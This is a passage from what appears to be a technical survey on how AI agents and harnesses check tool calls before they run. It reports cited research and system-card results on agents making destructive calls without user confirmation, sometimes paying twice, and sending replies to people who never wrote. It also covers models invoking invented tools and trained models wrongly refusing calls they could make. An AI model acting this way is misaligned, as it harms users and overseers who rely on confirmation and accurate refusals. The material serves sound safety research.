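C(28,k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 28, and the factor of 2 covers uneven splits in either direction. A split this uneven would occur by chance about four times in a thousand, so the empty record very probably caused errors. The size of the effect is less certain, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 3 to 13 points.

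A small test can easily miss such an effect. With five disagreeing pairs, even a split of five to none gives p = 0.06. At this example's rate of 28 disagreements in 200 pairs, a tester would need about 43 pairs just to expect six disagreements.

The difference in error rates measures how much harm the empty record did. To measure how often the agent checked, the tester has to sort the 200 corrupted runs by outcome. Suppose the agent checked in 131 runs (about 66%), failed cleanly in 37 and failed silently in 32. The clean failures did no damage, but they left the shop without its list. Counting them as errors raises the error rate in the corrupted runs from 16% to 34.5%.

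The exact test also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the tester runs 20 pairs in each of ten repositories, one confusingly written repository could produce most of the errors. A better design uses many repositories and helpers, with only a few pairs in each. Otherwise, the tester should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole repositories instead of single pairs.

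## Checks made before a call takes effect

An agent that doesn't check its own inputs can still work safely if the harness checks each call before running it. Some failures produce no error, so waiting for errors is not enough. Among runs in which every call passed validation, Gurram found that one wrong argument made the agents fail 186 of the 277 tasks they solved without it.

A check before the call can be a fixed rule in ordinary code or a judgement by a language model. Fixed rules are fast and always return the same result given the same facts, but each one covers only the cases its author anticipated.

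### Three tests for a shell command

Coding agents do much of their work by writing shell commands. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, built a verifier that runs three tests on a command before the shell executes it:

- The shell must be able to parse the command. Bash, a common Linux shell, has a setting that reads a command without running it.
- The program that the command names must exist on the computer.
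- The program must accept the command's flags, which are options such as `-r` or `--force`. The verifier collects each program's flags from its help text and manual. If it finds none, it lets the command through.

The benchmark has 9,930 commands for 482 programs. Of these commands, 1,986 are valid and come from a public collection of examples. Althoubi made the other 7,944 by damaging valid commands. They are split equally among four faults: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, a wrong long flag and a wrong short flag.

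The verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and raised a false alarm on 10.0% of the valid ones. The first two tests caught every fault they check for and raised no false alarms. The flag test caught 91.6% of the wrong flags and raised all 198 false alarms. In each false alarm, the flag was real, but the verifier had failed to extract it from the help text.

Althoubi reduced false alarms to 7.0% by not judging flags with one dash and several letters, such as `-xzf`, which could be one flag or three. The benchmark contains no wrong flags of that form, so this change couldn't have lowered the detection rate.

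A check takes about 2.5 milliseconds once the verifier has read a program's help text. It prevents fewer silent failures than you would expect from its detection rate, because most of the invalid commands would have stopped with an error before doing anything. The shell reports a missing program, and most programs reject an unknown flag. The syntax test is more useful for scripts of several lines, because the shell may run the first lines before it reaches the error.

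The verifier also doesn't check whether a valid command is the right one. For example, `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"`, which deleted a developer's profile folder, parses, names a real program and uses two real flags.

### 69 false alarms in 1,000 commands

In the benchmark, 80% of the commands are invalid, so nearly every alarm is correct. A working agent probably issues far fewer invalid commands. All 42 commands that Althoubi collected from a Claude model were valid, but that sample is too small to estimate a rate.

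The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common invalid commands are:

correct share = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the share of commands that are invalid, d is the share of invalid commands that the verifier catches, and f is the share of valid commands that it wrongly flags. Suppose 2% of an agent's commands are invalid, with the same mix of faults as in the benchmark. Then out of 1,000 commands, 20 are invalid and 980 are valid.

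| Tests in use | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax and program name | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| The same, plus long flags | 15 | 23 | 39% |
| All flags except the ambiguous ones | 19 | 69 | 22% |
| All flags | 19 | 98 | 16% |

In the benchmark, 98% of alarms are correct for the version in the third row. The verifier is the same in both cases, and only the share of invalid commands differs.

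Althoubi recommends blocking a command only when it fails one of the first two tests, and warning the agent when a flag looks wrong. In this example, the agent would get 10 blocks, all correct, and about 78 warnings, 9 of them correct. Since a wrong flag usually causes an error anyway, a developer might reasonably turn the warnings off.

Even the first two tests can raise false alarms outside the benchmark. For example, a user may have defined a short name for a longer command, and the verifier's search for programs doesn't find such names.

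### Edits by line number and edits by text

Althoubi's second experiment concerns file edits, where silent failures are much more common. Suppose the online shop keeps its prices in a text file:

```
kettle: 40
toaster: 65
```

An agent reads the file and decides to lower the toaster's price to 60 by replacing line 2. Before the edit arrives, a colleague adds a lamp at the top of the file. Line 2 is now the kettle's, so the edit produces this:

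```
lamp: 25
toaster: 60
toaster: 65
```

The file no longer lists the kettle and now has two prices for the toaster, but no error has occurred. The edit would have worked if the agent had instead asked the tool to replace the text `toaster: 65` with `toaster: 60`. If the colleague had changed the toaster's price, the tool would have found no match and left the file unchanged. The quoted text works as a state check because the tool makes the change only if the file still contains what the agent read.

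Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files, wrote each edit in several formats, and then shifted lines or changed the indentation in the file before applying the edit. All the formats in the table worked when the file had not changed.

| How the edit identifies the place | Applied correctly after a change | Applied in the wrong place without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 18% | 0% |
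| Text, ignoring differences in spacing | 57% | 0% |
| Closest matching text | 98% | 2.3% |
| Standard diff, which quotes the surrounding lines | 38–54% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

The line-number figures come from files in which the lines had moved by one. Edits that named a function were also risky. Even though the file had not changed, 12.7% of them replaced a different function that had the same name.

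Exact matching rejects most edits to a file that has changed since the agent read it, but the agent can then read the file again and send a new edit. The tool also has to reject an edit if the text to be replaced appears more than once. When it used the first match instead, 2% of the exact edits went to the wrong place.

Looser matching is riskier in edits with several parts, because each part quotes less text. Closest matching made silent errors in 39% of these edits. Althoubi's own tool, Robust-Apply, accepts a close match only if it is at least 90% similar and clearly better than the next best one. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for ordinary closest matching.

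These tests measure whether an edit reaches the right place, not whether its content is correct. If the agent had written `toaster: 6`, every format would have put the wrong price in the file.

### A rule that applies to every write

Some preconditions concern what has to happen before a call. A bank, for example, wants its agent to verify a customer's identity before it changes anything in her account. A harness for the online shop could enforce a similar rule in a few lines:

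```python
ALLOWED_BEFORE_LOGIN = {"find_order", "verify_customer"}

def run_checked(call, session):
    if call.name not in ALLOWED_BEFORE_LOGIN and not session.verified:
        return "Not run: verify the customer's identity first"
    return run(call)
```

The harness sets `session.verified` when `verify_customer` succeeds, so the model can't bypass the rule by stating that it has checked.

In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026) tested a rule of this kind on 97 simulated banking tasks. The model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, received the bank documents it needed for each task. The researchers compared the rule with an unprotected agent and with a state machine, a program that moves the conversation through fixed phases such as greeting, verification and execution.

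| Agent | Tasks with a write before verification | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| State machine | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| Rule on every write | 0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

With the rule, none of the 467 writes ran before verification. The rule guarantees this if the code has no bugs, so the more informative result is that the agent still solved about as many tasks. The difference between 46.2% and 49.0% is within the variation Lim and colleagues saw when they repeated runs.

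The state machine also had a verification check, but it ran only when the state machine classified the conversation as being in the execution phase. When the classification was wrong, a write could go through unchecked. The state machine also limited which tools the model could use in each phase, which may partly explain why it solved so few tasks.

The rule had little to correct in this test, since 4.3% is only four tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 made a write before verifying in 41.7% of the same tasks. Written instructions reduced that to 15.6%, but the share of tasks it solved also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%. Lim and colleagues didn't try the rule on Haiku, so it isn't clear whether a model that breaks the rule so often would recover from the refusals and finish its work.

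### Rules that read the records

A rule can also use the current records, which makes it a state check. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) added four such rules to a simulated airline whose tools accept almost any well-formed call. For example, the cancellation tool checks that a booking exists but not whether the airline's policy allows the passenger to cancel it. In 78% of the cases where an agent based on GPT-4o-mini failed, the final records were wrong and no tool had reported an error.

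The four rules worked as follows:

- Refuse a cancellation that the fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken don't allow.
- Refuse a baggage change that breaks the allowance.
- Refuse any change to the number of passengers.
- Refuse a write to a record that the agent hasn't read in this conversation.

A refused call returns the reason, so the agent can try something else. With the rules, the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini solved rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat the GPT-5.2 test, though, and the 95% interval for its gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

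For GPT-4o-mini, most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a rule blocked at least one call. The success rate on those tasks rose from 14% to 33%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 47% to 52%, which could be due to chance.

The rules made little difference in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced their own conditions, because the harness only repeated the tools' checks. Rules in the harness are therefore most useful for tools that somebody else wrote and the developer can't change.

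### When the rule itself is wrong

Reddy and colleagues also reviewed the refusals. The cancellation rule was right all 161 times it refused a call, and it accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Another of the four rules was right in only 5% of its refusals, but the overall score did not reveal this because success still rose.

*NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system that turns written policies into rules for tool calls, gives an example of such a mistake. A shop policy told the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The first version of the resulting rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have succeeded. The shop code above would have the same fault if `verify_customer` were missing from its list. NOMOS finds such deadlocks by comparing each rule with the tools'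 schemas, which takes milliseconds and needs no model.

The opposite fault, a rule that never blocks a call, is harder to notice. Suppose a rule is meant to block refunds above $100 but reads an argument named `total`, while the tool's argument is named `amount`. If the program treats a missing argument as harmless, the rule lets every refund pass. *NOMOS* reports this fault in rules it adapted for another benchmark.

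A list of permitted tools can also be too short. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models wrote to judge agents' work. One of these programs left a permitted read-only query off its list and rejected all nine correct solutions to a banking task. Others accepted only one format for a value such as a currency code.

Developers should test each rule on at least one call it must refuse and one it must allow, to find both kinds of fault. They also have to decide what happens if the rule's code crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call proceed, which avoids false refusals in an experiment, but stopping the call is safer when it would issue a refund.

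### Looking for evidence against an action

Several systems have a language model check each write before it runs, because a model can read the customer's message and compare it with the order. No simple rule can determine whether she means the kettle or the toaster.

An agent can check a call before it takes effect by listing what must be true and then confirming it. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* that wrong actions often pass such checks. For example, an agent asked to split a dinner bill among the people who attended may confirm the amount and the names on the invitation but miss a message in which one guest cancelled.

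Their system, BLACKSWAN, looks for evidence against the action instead. When the agent writes code that would change something, the harness holds the code back and takes the model through three steps:

1. **Expect:** the model states what the action should achieve.
2. **Suspect:** it lists up to five specific ways in which the action could be wrong, and ties each one to a variable or argument in the code. It can't look anything up yet.
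3. **Test:** it investigates each suspicion with read-only calls and marks it as confirmed, dismissed or impossible to settle in advance.

A single confirmed suspicion stops the action, and the agent writes a new version using the evidence. Otherwise the action runs.

In the kettle example, the expected result would be a $40 refund to the customer for the cracked item. The model might flag the possibility that A-1042 is a different product, that she paid less than $40, or that somebody has already refunded her. It would then reread the order, find the status "refunded", and not issue the refund.

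Oh and colleagues tested BLACKSWAN on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for tasks such as payments. The table shows the share of tasks that the model Qwen3.5-27B solved on the harder part of the benchmark. In thinking mode, the model reasons at length before it answers.

| System | With thinking mode | Without |
|---|---|---|
| No check before writes | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| ACE, which adds advice learned from earlier tasks | 65.5% | 56.3% |
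| ACCORD, which looks for confirming evidence | 69.8% | 55.0% |
| BLACKSWAN | 84.7% | 81.5% |

BLACKSWAN beat the strongest rival by 14.9 points with thinking mode and by 25.2 points without it. (The 69.8% is the figure that ACCORD's developers reported. Oh and colleagues got 63.5% with their own version, because the original code wasn't public.)

The larger margin depends partly on how many worked examples the systems received. Oh and colleagues gave one example to every system they ran for this table. When ACCORD received three, its score without thinking mode rose from 55% to 69%. BLACKSWAN with no examples still did better than any rival with three, but by only 9.3 points.

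### Why writing the doubts down first helps

BLACKSWAN differs from ACCORD in two main ways. It asks how an action could be wrong, and it makes the model write down its suspicions before it looks for evidence. Oh and colleagues varied these separately, without thinking mode:

| What the model asks | Writes the points down first | Forms them while looking |
|---|---|---|
| How could this be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
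| What must be true? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Asking the model how the action could be wrong helped only when it wrote down the possible problems before checking any of them. Oh and colleagues' explanation is that a model that lists and checks problems at the same time tends to list those that look easy to resolve. With a written list, it has to give a verdict on every item.

The weakest version still solved 72.6% of the tasks, compared with 48.0% for an agent with no check, so neither difference can account for most of the gain over that agent. Part of the gain may come from other features of BLACKSWAN, which makes the agent read a tool's documentation before calling it and match the words of the task to the available tools.

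### What BLACKSWAN costs and lets through

On three of the four models tested, BLACKSWAN solved 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as the unprotected agent, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. It helped the strongest model, GLM-5.3-Flash, least, raising the share of tasks it solved from 77.5% to 83.5%. ACCORD made that model slightly worse.

BLACKSWAN rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked, while ACCORD rejected 8.4%. With so many rejections, an agent could get stuck, so Oh and colleagues limited it to three rewrites per step. After the third, the latest version of the action runs even if the model has just confirmed a suspicion about it. This keeps a benchmark task moving, but with a refund, the shop could pay even though the model has found evidence against the payment. A harness for destructive calls should stop at that point and ask a person.

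Asking a person would also help with ambiguous requests. If the customer's words fit both orders, no lookup can show which one she means, and the model may raise the same suspicion about every new version of the call. Oh and colleagues suggest treating a recurring suspicion as a reason to ask the user.

A check on writes can't directly catch a write that the agent never attempts, and missing changes were the most common error for every system in the study. BLACKSWAN partly makes up for this by checking what part of the task is not done yet when the agent declares it finished. It rejected that declaration in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones. It still left 16 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 25 for ACCORD.

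### Checking whether a goal is ready

A model can also check its current goal instead of its next call. In the *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the harness keeps a stack of goals, with the user's task at the bottom and the current goal on top. The model checks the current goal when it starts, after an error and after an important change in the environment. It judges whether the goal still serves the user's task and whether the agent can pursue it now.

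If something is missing, the harness adds it to the top of the stack as a new goal. If the goal doesn't serve the task, the harness returns to the goal below it. After two errors in a row, the model must also classify the cause as a missing precondition, a bad plan, a temporary fault or a dead end.

In one AppWorld task, the agent has to settle the cost of a dinner through a payment app. Its first call fails because it hasn't logged in. Without the loop, the agent keeps trying unauthorised calls and malformed logins until it runs out of steps. When the loop is used, the harness adds "log in" as a goal, the agent gets its access token, and the payments go through.

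The gains on the harder AppWorld tasks varied greatly by model:

| Model | No checks | Verify-Backtrack Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.6% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.1% | 60.0% |

For Qwen, the loop doubled tokens per task, from 223,000 to 449,000. Because the model solved more than three times as many tasks, tokens per solved task fell by 44%. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, tokens per solved task increased by 71%, although the success rate also rose.

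With only half of the design, GPT-4o solved fewer of the harder AppWorld tasks than it did with no loop. It solved 29.5% when the loop lacked the readiness check and 26.6% when it lacked the diagnosis after errors.

The loop handles failures that produce an error better than silent ones. The missing login caused an error that the model could read, but a refund for the toaster causes none. The refund also passes both parts of the check, because "refund the customer" is a sensible goal that the agent can pursue, and the model judges the goal before the agent has chosen the arguments. Going back changes only the plan, so it can't recover money that the shop has already sent.

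### A second model that checks the arguments

Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, had a separate model check each proposed call. Their benchmark, GuardianAgentBench, has 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. Before each step with tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs three checks at the same time:

- **Argument validation:** do the arguments fit the schema, and do they make sense in context?
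- **Tool coverage:** has the agent skipped a tool that the task requires?
- **Relevance and cost:** is the call redundant or beside the point?

If a check fails, the agent receives the reasons and can revise its plan up to twice. If the plan still fails, the harness blocks the call and alerts a person. A model makes each decision, even though Naik and colleagues call the checks rule-based, so they aren't as consistent as Althoubi's or Lim's rules. The checks also add three model calls before every step.

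With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the checks turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and 2 of 429 successes into failures. This 0.5% false-alarm rate is far lower than the flag test's.

Naik and colleagues tested the three checks only together, so the result doesn't show how well argument validation works on its own. Invalid or missing arguments made up about 15% of Claude Opus 4.5's failures in this harness. The checks fixed 20% of the failures, so at least some of the benefit must have come from the other two. The most common problem, at 46%, was that the agent never made a required tool call.

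Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the scenarios and graded the runs. People agreed with 56 of the 60 grades sampled, which supports the grading. But a model that helped write a scenario may spot its traps more easily than those in a real customer's request, so the checks could work less well in practice.

### What gets past rules and what gets past models

Fixed rules and model checks tend to miss different faults. For the refund, the comparison looks like this:

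| Fault | Fixed rule | Check by a model |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's identity is unverified | Stops every such refund | May miss it |
| The shop has already refunded the order | Stops it if the rule reads the order's record | Stops it if the model suspects this and looks |
| The order is for the toaster | Misses it | Can find it by reading her message |
| A note mentions that the shop has sent a replacement | Misses it, unless somebody wrote a rule for such notes | Can find it if the model opens the note |
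| The agent never makes the refund | Has no call to check | May notice when the agent declares the task finished |

A check done by a model can also repeat the agent's mistake. In BLACKSWAN and the Verify-Backtrack Loop, the same model proposes an action and checks it, so if it misread the customer's message when proposing the action, it may well misread it again when checking. A rule-based check doesn't depend on how the model interpreted the message, but it can't correct a misinterpretation either.

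Many policies need both kinds of check. Suppose the shop refunds an item only if it arrived damaged and the customer complained within 30 days. Code can compare the two dates, but a model or a person has to decide whether "there's a line down the side" describes damage. According to *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a check in code takes microseconds, while a model's judgement takes seconds and uses tokens.

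Letting a model decide which parts of a policy to check with code and which to check itself introduces its own errors. The model may assign code a part that code can't settle, and the harness then misses violations. It may also keep a simple date comparison for itself, which adds the cost of a model call every time. *Not Self-Decidable* reports that the models that miss the fewest violations also cost the most.

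A model is more likely to make a sorting error when a policy has more parts. If it sorts each part correctly 95% of the time and the parts are independent, it gets a five-part policy entirely right in about 77% of cases (0.95⁵). For a fixed policy like the shop's, a developer can sort the parts once and test the result, so a model doesn't have to sort them again for every refund.

BLACKSWAN may make up to 50 lookups before it releases a write, and an employee can refund the kettle during that time. The model's check should therefore run first. The rule that reads the order's status should run last, inside the refund tool and in the same database operation as the payment.

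## What training does to the habit of checking

Every check outside the model has a drawback, such as false alarms, extra model calls or the time needed to write a rule. Developers would need fewer of these checks if models habitually checked their own inputs. The habit would have to carry over to new tools, because no training set includes every tool a model might be given, such as a particular shop's refund function.

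Kovalenko and Redchych tested this on small open models in October 2026. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, a mailbox and a task list. They also built an online shop with 17 other tools, which they used only for testing.

### Three rules that a program can check

Each tool in EffectWorld has an effect type, which states what a call does to the world:

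| Effect | What a call does | Example in the shop | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a value from its arguments | Estimate a delivery date | Don't call it for a value you already know |
| Read | Looks at records without changing them | Open an order | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Change a delivery address | Read the record first |
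| Destructive | Deletes data, reaches other people or moves money | Refund an order | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Sending an email counts as destructive because it can't be undone. Each tool's definition also specifies whether the tool is idempotent and which records it reads and changes.

A program called the replay verifier uses these declarations to decide whether an agent worked safely. It runs the agent's recorded calls again on a fresh copy of the records and tests three rules:

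1. The agent read a record before changing it.
2. The user confirmed a proposal before each destructive call.
3. The agent never repeated a write that isn't idempotent.

The verifier doesn't need a model as a judge, but it can't check whether the agent understood what it read. Searching the calendar counts as reading every event, so an agent that then moves the wrong meeting can still satisfy all three rules. A task therefore counts as solved only if the agent satisfies the rules, the final records are right, and nothing else has changed.

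### Training on correct examples

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Kovalenko and Redchych trained it on 5,976 correct runs of office tasks and about 15,000 conversations from public tool-use datasets. They left the original weights unchanged and trained 26 million added ones, which took about ten hours on one graphics processor. The system prompt stated the rules both before and after training.

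| Test | Tasks | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks of the nine kinds in the training data | 498 | 52.6% | 99.2% |
| The same nine kinds and eight new ones, with six irrelevant tools added | 775 | 51.7% | 81.5% |
| Online shop | 547 | 74.4% | 82.6% |

On the first test, the untrained model made 94 destructive calls without confirmation, and training removed practically all of them.

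The second result is weaker than it looks. Kovalenko and Redchych present it as a gain on unseen kinds of task, but more than half the kinds in that test also appeared in training. On those nine, success rose from 46% to 99%. On the eight new kinds, it rose only from 57% to 60%, and the average hides large changes in both directions:

| New kind of task | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
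| Cancel an event when the user says there is no need to ask | 31.9% | 100% |
| Delete one of two events with the same title, given its date | 51.7% | 58.6% |
| Reply to somebody who never wrote | 74.5% | 19.1% |
| Two contacts share a first name (two kinds) | 0% | 0% |
| The other three kinds | 100% | 100% |

When an email doesn't exist, the correct response is to say so. The trained model had learned to complete tasks, and it often sent a message to someone anyway.

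When two contacts share a first name, the agent has to ask which one the user means. No version of the model in the study ever asked, and one version invited the wrong person to 22 of 45 meetings.

Some training tasks required the agent to ask for a missing meeting time. After training, the model solved 22.5% of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard conversations in which a required value is missing, up from 15.5%. But learning to notice an empty required argument, such as a missing time, evidently didn't teach the model to look for a second contact with the same name, which appears only in a search result.

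### Paying without asking

In the shop, the trained model solved more tasks than the untrained model and made fewer unnecessary calls, but it followed the safety rules less well. It made 24 destructive calls without confirmation, while the untrained model made 7.

Training weakened habits that the model already had, which hurt performance most on tasks to buy an item. The untrained model solved 75% of these tasks, while the first two trained versions solved 21% to 39%, mainly because they paid without asking. If the user then complained about the wording of the answer, these versions sometimes paid again. On tasks to change a delivery address, success fell from 88% to between 38% and 45% because the models no longer read the order first.

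Unconfirmed destructive calls also rose in three other small models, from 1, 2 and 2 before training to 45, 6 and 39 afterwards. But these models solved only 8% to 14% of the shop tasks before training, so they probably had fewer chances to pay for anything then.

Kovalenko and Redchych think the model had learned to associate confirmation with the names of the office tools, since it was never given the effect types. They trained another version with the effect types in the tools' descriptions and with different tool names in a third of the office runs. Unconfirmed destructive calls fell from 24 to 19, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of purchases made properly after a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%. They haven't tried renaming the tools in every run, which might work better.

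A harness can use the same declarations more reliably. It can require the user to confirm before any tool marked as destructive runs, and this works even for tools the model has never seen, if the developer has marked them correctly.

### Refusals in public data

Kovalenko and Redchych's first trained model scored 99% on the familiar office tasks but failed badly elsewhere. Training lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 31.4% on the questions that the Berkeley leaderboard's developers wrote. The untrained model had made a call for all 400 simple questions about Python functions. The trained model answered 374 of them without a call, and in 255 of those answers it told the user it had no access to the tool it had just received.

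The cause was the public data. About 780 conversations from one dataset contained stock refusals saying that the assistant's tools couldn't do the job. The small model learned to refuse almost any request for a computation in this way. The office tests didn't reveal this because every task in them either needed a tool call or was plainly off-topic.

Removing 1,751 conversations with such refusals, and limiting other examples that began without a tool call, brought accuracy back to 84.8%. But the filter also removed examples of justified refusals, so the model called a tool more often when none was suitable. The table compares this version with several attempts to repair it.

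| Training data | Correct calls (Berkeley) | Declined when no tool fitted | Shop tasks solved | Unconfirmed destructive calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 88.8% | 74.4% | 7 |
| Unfiltered | 31.4% | 95.8% | 79.0% | 37 |
| Filtered | 84.8% | 75.0% | 82.6% | 24 |
| Filtered, plus tasks whose tool is missing | 87.0% | 75.0% | 77.9% | 42 |
| Filtered, plus tools that nearly fit | 86.7% | 89.6% | 73.9% | 64 |

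Training the model to decline when a tool was missing didn't teach it to decline when the available tool was unsuitable. Learning that required examples with a tool on the right topic that couldn't do the job, such as a mortgage calculator for a question about compound interest. These examples brought performance on such questions back to the untrained model's level, but they made confirmation in the shop much worse, with success on refunds of delivered orders falling from 86% to 5%. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the model had learned to choose more sharply between calling and declining, and skipped the confirmation that should come in between.

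### Why examples of mistakes did not help

Kovalenko and Redchych built about 7,600 pairs of turns to show the model what it should not do. Each pair contains a correct and a wrong continuation of the same conversation. In one type of pair, the correct turn asks before deleting an event and the wrong one deletes it without asking.

They compared three ways of using the pairs. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for every token in the wrong part of a turn:

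penalty = −log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the token. The penalty is large when the model is likely to write the token and close to zero when it isn't. Negative preference optimisation uses a similar penalty but limits how strongly it can change the model. The third method was ordinary preference training. A control model got the same amount of further training on correct examples alone.

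| Further training | Mixed office tasks solved | Shop tasks solved | Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct examples only | 81.3% | 83.7% | 24 |
| Unlikelihood | 77.8% | 62.9% | 16 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 77.4% | 71.3% | 16 |
| Preference training | 78.7% | 67.1% | 5 |

The penalties also suppressed correct actions that resembled the wrong ones. One type of pair penalised handling items one at a time when one call could handle them all. After unlikelihood training, success on shop tasks that involve adding several items to a cart fell from 96% to 30%.

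There was also little left to unlearn, because training on correct examples had already cut the probability of the tokens in the wrong turns to roughly a thousandth of what it was. Telling the model that a guess is wrong also doesn't show it how to ask, so none of these versions asked about the ambiguous contacts either.

Preference training made the model more careful with payments, but the share of shop tasks it solved fell by about 17 percentage points. Ross and colleagues saw a similar trade-off. The other methods' apparent gain in safety is less certain. When Kovalenko and Redchych repeated negative preference optimisation with a different random seed, unconfirmed destructive calls rose from 16 to 53.

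### Reasoning and invented tools

Most strong models now go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training favours the attempts that earn a higher reward. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked whether using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning affects how well models check the most basic precondition of a call, that a suitable tool exists.

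The test used requests written for 296 tools, but gave the model either no tool or only an unrelated one. The correct response was to say that the necessary tool wasn't available. The model failed if it called an invented tool, used the unrelated one, or answered as if it had the information. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the responses.

The researchers varied reasoning through reinforcement learning, distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), and switching a thinking mode on and off. They also compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same family.

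| Model | Change | Failures with no tool | Failures with an unrelated tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning on tool tasks, with reasoning | 34.8% → 90.2% | 54.7% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | The same, without reasoning | 34.8% → 41.4% | 54.7% → 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking mode switched on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
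| DeepSeek, 671B | V3 compared with R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi K2, 1T | Ordinary compared with thinking version | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

Failures rose in every comparison. They also rose when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B only on school math problems, which involve no tools, so the model wasn't just repeating a habit from tool training.

But the size of the effect varies greatly. For Kimi K2 without tools, the count rises from about 3 to 13 of 296 responses. The rates with an unrelated tool may also be too high, because the prompt contained instructions for making calls but no mention of declining.

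The comparison of models trained with and without reasoning is the best evidence that reasoning itself matters, since both had the same data and reward. But the reasoning model also learned far more. Its score on the tool tasks rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other model reached only 0.28, so some of the difference in failures could come from how much training changed each model.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because after reinforcement learning with reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B followed instructions almost as well as before, and its score on the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks rose from 13.6% to 23.5%.

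Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on this model:

| Remedy | Failures with no tool | Failures with an unrelated tool | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| An instruction not to use tools it hasn't received | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Preference training reversed about 60% of the rise in failures but also erased about half of the gain on tool tasks. Yin and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off, which is a strong conclusion to draw from testing two remedies on one model. In EffectWorld, training on examples with tools that nearly fit taught a model to decline without making its ordinary calls less accurate, although it got worse at confirmation.

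### Rewards that never pay for declining

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know*, blames scoring that rewards guessing, which Trinh and colleagues also criticised in benchmarks. Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs λ points and declining earns nothing. With a chance p of being right, answering is worthwhile only when

p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ)

When λ is zero, as it was in Yin and colleagues' mathematics training, the model should attempt an answer if it has any chance of being right. When λ is 1, it should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Ravikumar proposes that benchmarks score correct, wrong and declined answers separately.

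This would explain why training on mathematics made the invented-tool problem worse. It also fits a result in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), where rewarding only correct final answers raised the number of turns with tool calls from 2.2 to 6.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Yin and colleagues' model without reasoning was trained with the same reward, and its failures rose much less. Ravikumar's paper is an argument based on other people's results and includes no new experiment.

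Evidence from outside tool use is mixed. Ravikumar cites a test by Kirichenko and colleagues in which reasoning training made models 24% worse on average at declining questions they should not answer. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites one study that found reinforcement learning can reduce invented facts when it follows training on worked examples, and another that found it often increases them even in that case.

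No published study seems to have repeated Yin and colleagues' comparison on current closed models. To do so, outsiders would need versions of the same model with and without the reasoning training, and companies rarely offer both.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Companies publish some of their own results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits by the user. OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the model worked during reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

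The next step, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes, was to train the model to undo its own changes after a long task while keeping the user's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares four models, with 1 as the best possible score:

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Preserves the user's work when undoing changes | Undoes its own changes perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
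| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
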